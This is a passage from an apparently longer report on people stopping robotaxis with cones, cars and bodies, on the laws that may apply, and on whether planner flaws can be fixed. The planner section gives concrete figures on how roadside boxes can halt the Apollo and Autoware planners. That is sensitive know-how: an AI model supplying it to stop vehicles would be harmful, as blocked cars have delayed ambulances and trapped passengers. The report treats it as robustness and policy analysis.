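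## What has happened when people obstructed vehicles on public roads

In the best-documented cases of deliberate obstruction, people stopped robotaxis with traffic cones, their own cars or their bodies, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they used published research. Most of these stops caused the companies only short delays and some cleaning, but a few left passengers trapped inside while strangers attacked the car. Some accidental stops blocked ambulances, which gives a better idea of how serious a deliberate stop could become.

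### Denver, autumn 2026

Waymo began offering rides in part of Denver in September 2026. Police say a man has since repeatedly stopped his car in front of Waymo vehicles, placed traffic cones around them and thrown eggs. He used the cones "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", according to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

Accounts differ on who counted the attacks. According to Slashdot, Waymo counts at least 30, and a company investigator reported seven of them to the police, who believe one man was behind all seven. Stumpf attributes the figure of 30 to the police report. The link to a single man is therefore strongest for those seven.

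Waymo temporarily took the egged cars out of service. Cleaning them cost about $2,000 in total, according to Tangermann. That is less than $70 for each of the 30 attacks, not counting lost fares. Nobody has reported an injury or permanent damage, and prosecutors had charged no one by early December.

Neither Stumpf nor Tangermann reports how long the cars stood still or how they got away. It's also unclear how much the cones helped to stop them, since the Toyota already blocked the way ahead. Tangermann writes that Waymo's cars treat cones as marking areas they may not enter, which would explain why a car might stay stopped after the man had driven off.

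### The cone protests in San Francisco, 2023

Safe Street Rebel's "Week of Cone" began in early July 2023, before the state commission's vote on robotaxis, which was planned for July 13. Mission Local describes a Saturday night when four people on bicycles set out at about 9.30 p.m. and stopped three cars before going home at 11. On their most successful night that week, they stopped about ten, including at least one Cruise car they caught more than once.

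The commission did not vote until August. By then the group had used cones to stop driverless cars dozens of times, according to an NPR report republished in LAist's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*, and its members were still going out at night. A car stopped this way flashed its orange side lights, and the protesters told Mission Local that company crews could arrive within ten minutes.

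Taylor quotes Cruise as saying that the protesters had little effect on its fleet, and the numbers support this. Waymo had about 100 cars on the city's streets at any time that summer, and Cruise had 300 at night. Ten stops would have affected at most 2.5 per cent of these cars. If each stop lasted ten minutes, the two companies lost less than two hours of driving in total. Neither NPR nor Mission Local reports an injury.

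The protests are only slightly connected to the research on planners. NPR quoted Ziwen Wan, the PlanFuzz study's first author, on why driverless cars behave oddly, but the study had not tested Cruise's or Waymo's software.

### Passengers in a stopped car

Late on 9 May 2026, Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo at a traffic light in San Francisco when two men approached. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, one of them grabbed the bumper and the car did not move. The men smashed its windows and climbed on it. Watson asked remote support to move the car, but they declined.

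The attack lasted about ten minutes, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), and Watson had no way to sound the horn. He reported a possible cut from the glass, sought therapy, and said he had feared the men would kill him. Both accounts rely on one San Francisco Chronicle article, and neither explains how the attack ended. Waymo has refused to give Watson its video of the incident.

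The remote staff had a defensible reason to refuse to move the car. A car that pulls away can drag or crush someone holding its bumper, and an employee watching through cameras can't easily judge that risk. But a human driver who feared for a passenger's life might well have reversed, edged forward or at least made a noise. The lack of a horn is hardest to defend, because sounding one wouldn't have risked running anyone over.

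No change to a safety buffer would have helped Watson, because the attackers exploited the rule against driving into people, which protects everyone else on the street. The same is true of a case reported by 404 Media. Two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo, harassed the woman inside and asked for her phone number. She shouted at them to move, but they kept blocking the car.

In other cases, attackers damaged cars with passengers inside. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) describes a man accused of four attacks that summer. In July he allegedly dived on to the bonnet of one car and put a cone on its roof sensors. In August he allegedly stamped on the windscreen of another until it caved in, with a passenger inside. The New York Sun's *Vandals Target Self-Driving Taxis, Tag Them With Graffiti*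 describes masked people who surrounded a stationary Waymo and spray-painted it with a passenger inside. Police said it was one of three such incidents in the Mission District that evening.

Police have ended some of these obstructions by moving people away from the vehicle. ABC7's *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* reports that a crowd in San Francisco blocked an empty Waymo and sat on it shortly before 2 a.m. At one point, three Waymos had stalled. Officers cleared the crowd, and the car drove on without visible damage. Motor1 reports that officers in Austin made a group step away from a Waymo it was obstructing. A woman there said a man had grabbed her phone and hurt her finger.

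The most destructive attacks have gone beyond obstruction. A crowd in San Francisco destroyed a Waymo in February 2024, and Fortune (2024) could not establish whether the motive was hostility to robotaxis or a celebration that got out of hand. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people smashed several Waymos and set some on fire. No riders or employees were hurt, according to Fortune (2025), but police warned that burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases.

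### What remote staff can do

A stopped robotaxi can get help from a remote worker. Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in the Philippines.

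These agents advise the car but do not steer it. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a specialist response team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle. Particle News, a news aggregator, describes that team's tool as one that prompts the car forward at 2 mph. At that speed a car could clear a traffic lane in a few seconds, which might free a blocked street, but anyone on foot could keep up with it, so the tool would not have got Watson away from the two men.

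The connection itself is fast, with a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad (Waymo, 2026). The long waits come from too few people handling too many requests, as happened during the accidental stoppage caused by the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times that day, and emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

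If 700 cars asked for help at the same moment, each of the 70 agents would have ten requests, and at two minutes per request, the last cars would wait 18 minutes before anybody looked at them. Ten cars stopped by cones would add little to the agents' workload. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Koopman was concerned about thousands of cars stopping together, which nobody has yet caused deliberately by placing objects in front of them.

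More than 60 Waymos had to be moved out of the way, according to *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews. Sam Cooper, a Waymo representative, told a city hearing that the company "did not perform well" that day. Waymo has since updated its software for dark traffic lights and promised to stay in contact with the city during large events.

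### When a stopped car blocks an ambulance

The clearest evidence of danger to third parties comes from accidental stoppages. In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a gunman in Austin killed three people and injured 15. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance heading to the scene. The ambulance took another route. A police officer moved the car within two minutes of reaching it, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reports from a video.

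A worse blockage followed a few streets away, where four or five Waymos stood in a corridor that firefighters had set up for ambulances, with ambulances queuing behind them. The Austin Chronicle reports that firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic lights went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the crews contacted remote assistance.

City officials said that the first blockage did not affect patient care or the overall response, but that statement does not cover the queue of ambulances. The cars in the corridor delayed emergency crews by several minutes during a mass shooting, and it's unclear whether the delay changed anyone's outcome. The same delay could have mattered a great deal if a victim in a waiting ambulance had been in cardiac arrest, or if there had been no other street to take.

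In another accidental blockage, a Waymo robotaxi obstructed emergency crews for more than three minutes during a fatal gas explosion in Dallas. A remote worker added to the delay by asking a police officer for identification, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details deserve some caution, and it doesn't attribute any death to the delay. Checking identity is sensible, since anybody could pretend to be a police officer to have a car moved, but it takes time during an emergency.

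San Francisco told state regulators that driverless cars also directly affected the fire department's response in three events during the power cut. The city admitted that its records were incomplete.

According to Austin's fire service, a Waymo drove into the scene of a fire in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water. Driverless cars have obstructed emergency crews since the early days of robotaxi services. San Francisco officials counted 92 incidents of all kinds involving Cruise cars in the second half of 2022, though only a few affected emergency crews (Fortune, 2023). In the summer of 2023, the city's police and fire departments counted 55 cases over six months in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue work.

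All of these blockages were accidental, but a car stopped on purpose would have the same consequences. The person who stopped it might also prolong the delay by staying beside it, as Watson's attackers did. However, emergency crews can go round a single car on most streets, and the worst accidental blockages involved several cars at once.

### Traffic jams and rear-end crashes

Large accidental stoppages can also stop ordinary traffic. On the evening of 4 July 2026, Waymos got stuck among the crowds and traffic leaving San Francisco's fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote in a letter to the state, quoted by Barmann, that they "became immobilized in travel lanes, blocking key streets". Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo. The streets were already congested, though, so it's hard to say how much of the jam the cars caused.

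A stopped car may also obstruct cyclists. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, mentions a lawsuit by a San Francisco cyclist who says she suffered brain and spinal injuries in a collision with Waymos that were blocking a bike lane. Her allegation concerns an accidental obstruction, but the injuries she describes are far more serious than any reported from the cone protests.

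Wan and colleagues warned that a needless stop could lead to a rear-end crash, and human drivers have hit Waymos that slowed or stopped for good reason. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports one such accident from August 2026. The Waymo was giving way to a pedestrian, according to the company, and police cited the driver behind for following too closely. According to Westword, two of the three fatal collisions involving Waymos also began when a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. One was standing in traffic and the other was slowing to turn into a car park.

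These were ordinary manoeuvres that the driver behind should have expected. A car that brakes because of a box beside the road gives less warning, so each such stop probably carries a higher risk of a crash. But caution does not appear to have made the fleet dangerous overall. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers in the same cities. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that the company reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that human drivers' mistakes had caused most of them.

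The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so a car travelling at 65 mph hits a stationary one with nearly seven times the energy of a car at 25 mph. InsideEVs, which published Stumpf's article, reports that Waymo has taken its robotaxis off all American highways after a ban in California. While that lasts, Waymo's robotaxis can't have the highway crash that Wan and colleagues simulated.

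### No reliable rate

Nobody publishes a count of deliberate obstructions across the United States, so there is no meaningful rate per mile. The 30 eggings in Denver are not enough to estimate one, because Stumpf does not give Waymo's mileage in that city and one man may be responsible for all of them. Waymo's whole fleet drove about 50 million miles between the start of September and early December 2026, based on Stumpf's figure of 4 million a week. That works out to one Denver egging for every 1.7 million miles driven by the whole fleet.

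There are figures for related events. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a compilation of data from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), lists 7.1 collisions and 13 complaints per 100,000 Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025. Austin has logged 248 incidents with driverless cars since 2023, but these include near misses and ignored police directions as well as stalled cars, and the city does not verify them. CNN's investigation, which Maxwell summarises, documented hundreds of incidents of many kinds. Waymo answered that they were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, which is true, but that fraction doesn't measure how often its cars get in the way of fire crews.

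California collects more relevant data on what the CPUC calls stoppage events, in which a driverless car has stopped and is not moving when it should be. For years the state did not require detailed reports of these events, but operators with more than 300 passenger trips a quarter must now report them, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. The public may not see the results. Waymo at first withheld the number of cars that stalled in the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a later filing, Waymo voluntarily disclosed its data for that event but continued to claim confidentiality for its quarterly stoppage figures.

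Even complete figures would miss some incidents. A car waiting because somebody is standing in front of it arguably isn't one that "should be" moving, so an attack like the one on Watson might not count as a stoppage event. The rules also cover only passenger services, not delivery robots. All the cases described here involve robotaxis, but that doesn't show that people leave delivery robots alone.

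The same records would be a poor guide to whether anyone has used a published attack. The man in Denver, the cone protesters and Watson's attackers all acted in plain view. If someone left boxes beside a road and a car stopped for them, the operator might record an ordinary stall and never look for whoever left them. The lack of a known case is therefore good evidence that published attacks are not a popular way to stop robotaxis, but much weaker evidence that nobody has tried one.

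## Whether the law deters obstruction and makes operators prepare for it

In November 2026, prosecutors in Denver declined to charge the man who had been stopping Waymo cars and throwing eggs at them. Tangermann quotes Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the district attorney: "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Slashdot reports that prosecutors considered it a civil matter. But Jablow said that his office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to stop him. Officials were still investigating on 3 December, according to Stumpf.

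Waymo disputes the claim that there was no damage, because it had to pay for cleaning and take cars out of service. Several offences in Colorado don't require damage.

### What Colorado law forbids

The closest fit is the section *Hindering transportation* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without lawful authority "forcibly stops and hinders" a vehicle that provides transport to the public. Other sections could also apply.

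| Offence | What the person must do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Hindering transportation | Forcibly stop and hinder a vehicle serving the public | Petty offence |
| Obstructing a highway | Make a road impassable, or passage unreasonably inconvenient or hazardous, at least recklessly | Petty offence |
| Criminal mischief | Knowingly damage someone's property | Petty offence below $300, more serious above |
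| Second-degree criminal tampering | Tamper with property in order to injure, inconvenience or annoy | Class 2 misdemeanour |
| Throwing missiles at vehicles | Knowingly throw any object or substance at a vehicle | Civil infraction |
| False imprisonment | Knowingly confine or detain a person without consent | Class 2 misdemeanour, or a felony in some cases |
| Endangering public transportation | Tamper with a public vehicle or its facilities, intending a malfunction that puts lives at risk | Class 3 felony |

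Jablow's statement makes most sense as a comment on criminal mischief. The charge would probably be minor even if cleaning costs count as damage, because the statute adds up damage only within "a single criminal episode". Even if Waymo's $2,000 cleaning bill covered only the seven eggings it reported to the police, the average would be $286, which is below the $300 threshold, so a typical egging would be a petty offence. The law firm Shouse Law Group lists a maximum penalty of ten days in jail and a $300 fine.

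Prosecutors may have called the case civil because it involved throwing eggs. Colorado reduced throwing something at a vehicle from a petty offence to a civil infraction on 1 March 2022 (Colorado Code, *Throwing Missiles at Vehicles*, 2022).

A man who parks in front of a robotaxi and surrounds it with cones seems to have hindered transportation, if a court accepts that blocking a car counts as stopping it "forcibly". He may also have obstructed a street. Jablow's one-sentence explanation covers neither offence. Prosecutors may have had other reasons for not bringing charges, since a petty offence carries little punishment and police had traced the Toyota only to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers.

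Tampering carries up to 120 days in jail, and a person who traps taxis and throws eggs at them clearly means to cause annoyance. But the offence is tampering with property, which might cover putting a cone on a car's bonnet and is less likely to cover putting one on the road in front of it.

### Passengers and people in danger

Holding a car in place may also be false imprisonment if there is a passenger inside. In Colorado, this becomes a felony if the offender uses force or threats and holds an adult for at least 12 hours, so a ten-minute attack like the one on Sherman Watson would normally be a misdemeanour there. The offender must also act knowingly, so someone who blocks a car with dark windows could say they thought it was empty, although that excuse fails once the passenger shouts.

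A defence lawyer's argument that the passenger was free to open the door and leave would be weak if the people outside were hostile. Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, warns riders not to grab the steering wheel, so a passenger can't drive away either. In a case described in The Autopian's *Waymo incident that trapped harassed passengers in car*, a passenger called both 911 and Waymo's support line. The article raises the question of whether the legal standards for what people may do in self-defence could reasonably be applied to a machine. Until somebody answers that question, a robotaxi passenger depends more on the police than a driver does.

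The felony of endangering public transportation covers cars that carry the public, but it would be hard to prove. The offender must tamper with the vehicle, or with something built to support or control its movement, and must intend a malfunction that would create a substantial risk of death or serious injury. Someone who left boxes near a motorway exit ramp to make a robotaxi brake hard might have that intent, but a court would also have to decide whether leaving the boxes was tampering and whether a planner that reacted as programmed had malfunctioned. Reckless endangerment, a lesser offence also in the Colorado Revised Statutes (2020), fits better because it requires no intent to harm anyone.

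### In the lane and beside it

A crate in the middle of a lane stops every driver, so it easily meets Colorado's definition of an obstruction. The roadside boxes in Wan and colleagues' study are much harder to classify, because it is unclear whether a road counts as impassable if only the robotaxi stops.

A prosecutor could argue that the boxes made passage "unreasonably inconvenient" for the taxi and everyone stuck behind it. The statute also covers obstructions that arise from a person's acts combined with "the acts of others", though it's doubtful that a decision by the taxi's planner counts as an act. The defence would answer that the taxi company's software caused the obstruction, not the boxes. Both arguments are reasonable. A charge of hindering transportation fits less well because nobody has used force, and a tampering charge fits even less well because nobody has touched the car.

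Proving intent is the larger obstacle to a conviction, even though recklessness is enough for obstructing a highway. Recklessness roughly means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Someone who has read that boxes can stop a certain planner knows of the risk, but their boxes look the same as those of a resident who knows nothing about it and has put two out for collection. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as messages, a video of the person waiting to film the car, or similar boxes at several narrow places on different nights.

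Footage from the cars' cameras is good evidence against people who attack them directly. The San Francisco District Attorney charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism for incidents over three days in June 2024, and cameras in the Waymo vehicles had recorded every one. He was in court by 10 July. Someone who leaves boxes at the roadside and goes home may never appear in the stopped car's footage, though another car could have passed and filmed them setting up.

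### California, Arizona and England

California prosecutors have relied mainly on vandalism charges, which become more serious when the damage exceeds $400. The San Francisco District Attorney charged a man with four counts of vandalism over four alleged attacks on Waymos in the summer of 2025. The announcement lists no charge for stopping a vehicle or detaining anyone, although one of the cars had a passenger. Damage is easier to prove than obstruction or detention because a repair bill can document it.

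California's Vehicle Code also makes it a misdemeanour to throw any substance at a vehicle on a public road, so the Denver eggings would have been crimes there even if they caused no damage. Its Penal Code makes it an offence to wilfully and maliciously obstruct someone's free movement in a street. That offence fits someone who stands in front of an occupied taxi better than someone who stops an empty one.

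Arizona, where Waymo also operates, has a broader offence. According to the text published by FindLaw, it is a misdemeanour to knowingly and maliciously interfere with the running of a vehicle "in any other manner" than by breaking or tampering with it. A prosecutor could use this against somebody who left boxes beside a lane to stop a taxi, and would have to prove malice but not damage, force or a blocked road.

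In England and Wales, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 requires damage, but courts have interpreted the word broadly. In Hardman (1986), protesters had painted a pavement with a water-soluble mixture, and the court treated this as damage because the council had paid to clean it off. By that reasoning, egg that costs money to remove might also count. The Highways Act 1980 makes wilful obstruction of a highway a separate offence.

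Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 comes closest to covering the planted box. It applies to anyone who intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, causes anything to be on or over a road when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Two boxes on a verge would not look dangerous to most people, but a court must also consider what the accused knew. Someone who had studied the planner before placing the boxes would therefore be in a worse position than someone who had left them out for recycling. The danger must be of injury or serious damage to property, and a taxi that merely waits in a quiet street creates no danger of either.

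None of these offences was written for automated vehicles. Britain's two Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on new offences of wrongful interference with such vehicles, including an aggravated offence for causing death, as the Law Commission of England and Wales and Scottish Law Commission record in their analysis of the responses. According to the Commissions' summary, their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), dealt with interference through amendments to the law on tampering with a vehicle's mechanism and taking a vehicle without permission, and through an aggravated offence of causing danger to road users. A tampering offence would not cover an obstacle, such as a box, that never touches the car, but an aggravated danger offence could apply if someone were badly hurt.

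### Security rules and safety rules

Makers might have to prepare for obstacle attacks even if the attackers go unpunished. UN Regulation 155, which the European Union, Britain and Japan apply but the United States does not, requires carmakers to assess and manage cybersecurity risks before they can sell a vehicle type. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. ISO/SAE 21434, the industry standard for this work, also focuses on a vehicle's electronics. Neither text clearly requires makers to consider an obstacle such as a cardboard box, which does not affect the electronics. They may still include such an attack in their analysis, and Regulation 155 does call for assessing relevant risks beyond those it lists.

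ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by inadequate design rather than by a fault, and an overcautious planner fits that description well. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. It also concerns harm to people, so engineers may count a stationary car as the safe result. Two boxes blown to the roadside by the wind are therefore within its scope if the stop could hurt someone, but the same boxes placed by an attacker may be outside both the safety standard and the security standards. The engineering problem is the same either way, so a careful maker would test for it anyway.

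American guidance goes further but is voluntary. In 2022 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, advised makers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that trigger false detections. The road-sign example shows that the agency was considering attackers who touch neither the vehicle nor its network. But all its examples involve deceiving the car's sensors, and they leave out real objects that the car perceives correctly.

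### Who reports a stop and who repairs the cause

Federal crash-reporting rules do not cover a robotaxi that stands still for an hour without being hit. California's utilities commission requires the stoppage reports described earlier. *California governor signs veto autonomous vehicle law*, a repost of a 2024 Verge article, describes a bill that would have added a second duty in the state, requiring manufacturers to report every quarter on vehicles that became immobilised. Governor Gavin Newsom supported the bill's aim but vetoed it because he thought the Department of Motor Vehicles could not meet its timetable.

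From 1 July 2026, California's AB 1777 lets police send a manufacturer a notice when its driverless car commits a moving violation, and the manufacturer has to report the notice, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. This closes the loophole that the San Francisco protesters complained about in 2023. But a car that waits in its lane because of two boxes may not have committed a moving violation.

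Another California bill, SB 1246, deals with driverless cars that have already stopped. It covers remote assistants, local technicians, emergency procedures and a manual override, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The legislature sent it to the governor in 2026. The office of Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, says it would give emergency crews the tools to respond when driverless cars break down or obstruct traffic. A breach would not be a crime, but an analysis by the California State Assembly describes civil penalties of up to $5,000 or $10,000 per violation, which a city attorney or county counsel could pursue in court. The bill's approach suits deliberate obstruction well, because an ambulance crew with a manual override can move a stopped car without knowing why it stopped.

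Denver has much less control. Its transport department told CBS News that Waymo may operate in Colorado if it can follow the traffic laws, and that the department has no regulatory role beyond that. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, Waymo praised the state's "welcoming regulatory environment".

The duty to repair comes mainly from federal law, which requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a safety defect. Driving decisions can count as defects. For example, InsideEVs reports that Waymo is recalling its robotaxis over how they handle human instructions. A planner that stops for roadside boxes would have a safety defect only if the stops created an unreasonable risk to safety. That seems plausible on a fast road or outside a fire station, but much less so on a side street, where a manufacturer could reasonably call the stop an inconvenience.

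### Is the existing law enough?

Existing offences cover most of what people have done to robotaxis. They don't depend on who or what is driving, and many require no damage. Robotaxis also film the people who attack them, which makes offenders easier to catch than ordinary vandals. On this view, Denver has an enforcement problem, and a new offence would add little to the ones prosecutors haven't used.

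The Denver case also shows how weak those offences can be as a deterrent. If prosecutors convicted the man of a single petty offence and he paid the maximum $300, 30 eggings would have cost him $10 each. A covert attacker has even less to fear, because the police may never learn of the attack. A new offence of deliberately obstructing an automated vehicle could settle the argument about objects beside the lane, but it would not make intent any easier to prove. Arizona's wording could be a model for drafting such an offence without mentioning automation.

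Duties on operators therefore look more useful against planted objects than tougher penalties for offenders. A company that must clear a blocked lane quickly has to prepare for both litter and sabotage. But such a rule could also give an attacker more leverage. If each of the 30 Denver incidents had brought a $10,000 penalty, Waymo would have owed $300,000, or 150 times its cleaning bill. Legislators could avoid this by penalising companies only when they leave a car in the way too long.

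## Whether attack findings make planners more robust, and at what cost

Publishing an attack helps defenders only if they can repair the planner, and a repair may make it worse at something else. Wan and colleagues traced each of the nine flaws they found to its cause and concluded that a simple patch could probably fix just one of them.

### Thresholds that stand in for intentions

A coding error makes a program do something its programmers did not intend, and a patch can correct it. Apollo's suspected error is in a check the planner makes before using the oncoming lane to pass a stationary vehicle. The check looks for objects that block the sensors' view, and it wrongly reacts to a box off the road. PlanFuzz found this flaw in about a second.

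In the other eight cases, the software probably did what its programmers intended, but the safety distance or rule they had chosen was too strict for the scene. Two of these flaws come from the buffer around stationary roadside objects, one from the buffer around vehicles moving in other lanes, and five from rules for predicting what others will do.

A planner can't observe an intention, so it relies on clues such as position. Before Apollo changes lane, for example, it looks for nearby vehicles within 2.5 m of the centre of the lane it wants to enter. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide and a car 2.11 m wide is following close behind, in the middle of Apollo's present lane. The near side of that car is

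3.5 − 2.11/2 = 2.445 m

from the centre of the target lane. This is within the limit, so Apollo gives up the lane change, although the other car is about 70 cm short of the lane line.

An engineer could reduce the limit to 1.75 m, half the width of the lane. But the planner would then ignore the car behind until it crossed the line, so it would get no early warning when a driver started to pull out.

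The rule for bicycles at a stop sign has a similar weakness. Apollo treats a bicycle within 5 m of a lane's centre as waiting its turn. Even if the lane is 3.6 m wide, that distance reaches 3.2 m past its edge, far enough to include a bicycle parked on the pavement. Apollo already had timeouts to end a pointless wait, but two parked bicycles were enough to defeat them all. A better rule might check whether the bicycle has a rider, but a detector that missed the rider would then put a cyclist at risk.

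### Passing closer

The lane-width flaw looks easier to repair because it depends on a single number. Apollo stopped between two boxes at the edges of a 2.7 m lane because it required 0.4 m on each side. For a car 2.11 m wide to fit, each buffer can be at most

(2.7 − 2.11) / 2 = 0.295 m

so the repair would cut Apollo's buffer by about a quarter. Autoware's 1.2 m buffer would have to shrink by three quarters.

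However, the same buffer applies to other stationary objects. With the smaller buffer, the planner would also let the car pass within 30 cm of a parked van whose driver might open the door. The car would also have less room for error. If the steering is off by 10 cm and the lidar misplaces the van by another 10 cm, a 40 cm gap shrinks to 20 cm and a 29.5 cm gap to 9.5 cm. Wan and colleagues warn that developers may already have tuned these settings for safety, in which case reducing them could make the car less safe.

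They suggest making the buffer depend on speed, since a slow car needs less room. A simple version, with numbers chosen only for illustration, would be

b(v) = 0.2 + 0.02 × v

where b is the buffer in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s (36 km/h) the buffer is 0.4 m, as in Apollo, and the lane counts as blocked. At 4.75 m/s (17 km/h) it is 0.295 m and the car just fits. The car could therefore slow down and drive between the boxes, as a careful human driver would.

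The planner would have to check the gap using the speed it could slow to, not its current speed. Otherwise it might brake for a blocked lane, find the lane open once it had slowed, speed up and brake again. Wan and colleagues say a good buffer would also depend on the size of the car and the state of the road, and they leave its design to future work.

Even the simple version would make an attacker's task harder. Its smallest buffer is 0.2 m, so the car needs 2.51 m in total, and each box would have to stick out almost 10 cm into the lane to stop it. Anyone could then see that the boxes were an obstruction. An attacker could still slow the car down with boxes at the edge.

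Wan and colleagues also propose detecting suspicious arrangements, such as boxes on both sides of a narrow lane. But the boxes don't need to be opposite each other. In Apollo they could be up to 5 m apart along the road, and in Autoware they could be anywhere within the 35 m that the software plans ahead. Residents put boxes out on both sides of a street on collection day. Suppose one such arrangement in 10,000 is deliberate. A detector that recognised 95 per cent of the deliberate ones but also flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones would raise more than 100 false alarms for every attack it caught.

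Even a correct alarm wouldn't help the car decide what to do, since a planted box is as solid as any other. An operator might do better to watch for several cars stopping at the same place, which would reveal the problem regardless of who left the boxes there.

### The opposite error

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes seven cars that drove between the cones marking a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In six events in April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones.

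Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 in May when it reached a construction zone. He said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, and then "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that a highway patrol car chased the robotaxi, which eventually left the zone and took an exit.

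The Waymo in the video that Wan and colleagues cite made the opposite error and stayed stuck beside cones that did not block its way. Engineers can't correct both errors by making a car more or less cautious around cones in general, because the car has to interpret what the cones mean.

According to Waymo, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both, so too little caution was only part of the explanation. A car may have driven into the construction zone while avoiding another hazard. Engineers therefore cannot adjust a planner's caution as a single setting, because making the car respond more strongly to one hazard can expose it to another.

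The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when the car might be in one. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated all the affected cars capable of driverless operation. It restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, giving up some service to reduce the risk of a crash. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

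The filing gives no figures on whether the updated cars slow down needlessly more often than before. They might, and a car that responds more strongly to cones could also be easier to delay with cones.

Other Waymo recalls also concern cars that kept going when they should have stopped. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

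These recalls don't show that rashness is more common than overcaution. A needless stop on a quiet street would rarely count as a safety defect, so recall records probably omit most of them. Recall law also gives companies a reason to prefer needless stops, because driving on at the wrong moment is more likely to force a recall.

### Training against the worst permitted scene

A single fixed buffer treats a cardboard box and a parked van alike. A learned planner can respond differently to each, and adversarial training is one way to teach it. The training tries to solve a min-max problem:

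min over θ of [ max over a in A of C(θ, a) ]

Here θ stands for the planner's adjustable settings and a for a scene (an arrangement of objects or the behaviour of other vehicles). A is the set of permitted scenes, and C is the cost to the planner, which can include collisions and delay. An attacking program searches A for the scene with the highest cost, and training then changes θ to reduce that cost.

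The choice of A largely determines what the planner learns. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a collision and 10 for a permanent stop, and the planner can choose between two buffers in the 2.7 m lane.

| Buffer | Boxes at both edges of the lane | Parked car whose door opens 35 cm into the lane | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0 (passes) | 100 (hits the door) | 100 |
| 0.40 m | 10 (stops) | 0 (passes) | 10 |

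If A contains only the boxes, the smaller buffer is better. If A also contains the car door, the larger buffer has the lower worst cost, so training will favor it even though it causes a needless stop between boxes. A planner that passed boxes at 0.25 m and parked cars at 0.40 m would have no cost in either scene, but it can learn this only if A contains both scenes.

Evaluations must also penalize standing still. If only collisions count, a car that never moves will get an excellent score, and training could make overcaution worse.

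Two studies from 2026 applied adversarial training to driving, and both measured the car's progress as well as its safety. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) retrained Plan-R1, a planner that generates a car's motion step by step, much as a language model generates text. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a method that works with several types of planner. Jian Sun and Wei Ma worked on both studies, so the results are not independent. Both studies ran all their tests in simulation, and the attackers were other vehicles, not objects left beside the road.

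### Keeping the scenes solvable and realistic

A planner cannot learn from a scene that no planner could solve. If five boxes leave a robot arm with no path, all values of the planner's parameters θ score the same, so training has no basis for choosing among them.

Nie and colleagues limit the attack to two hostile vehicles at a time. They also compare the planner in training with the original planner under the same attack. If both score 20 out of 100, the scene may be very hard, and the attack gets no extra weight. If the original scores 80 and the planner in training scores 60, training has made the planner worse at handling that scene, so the attack gets more weight. This comparison can't identify attacks that defeat both planners but that a better planner could survive.

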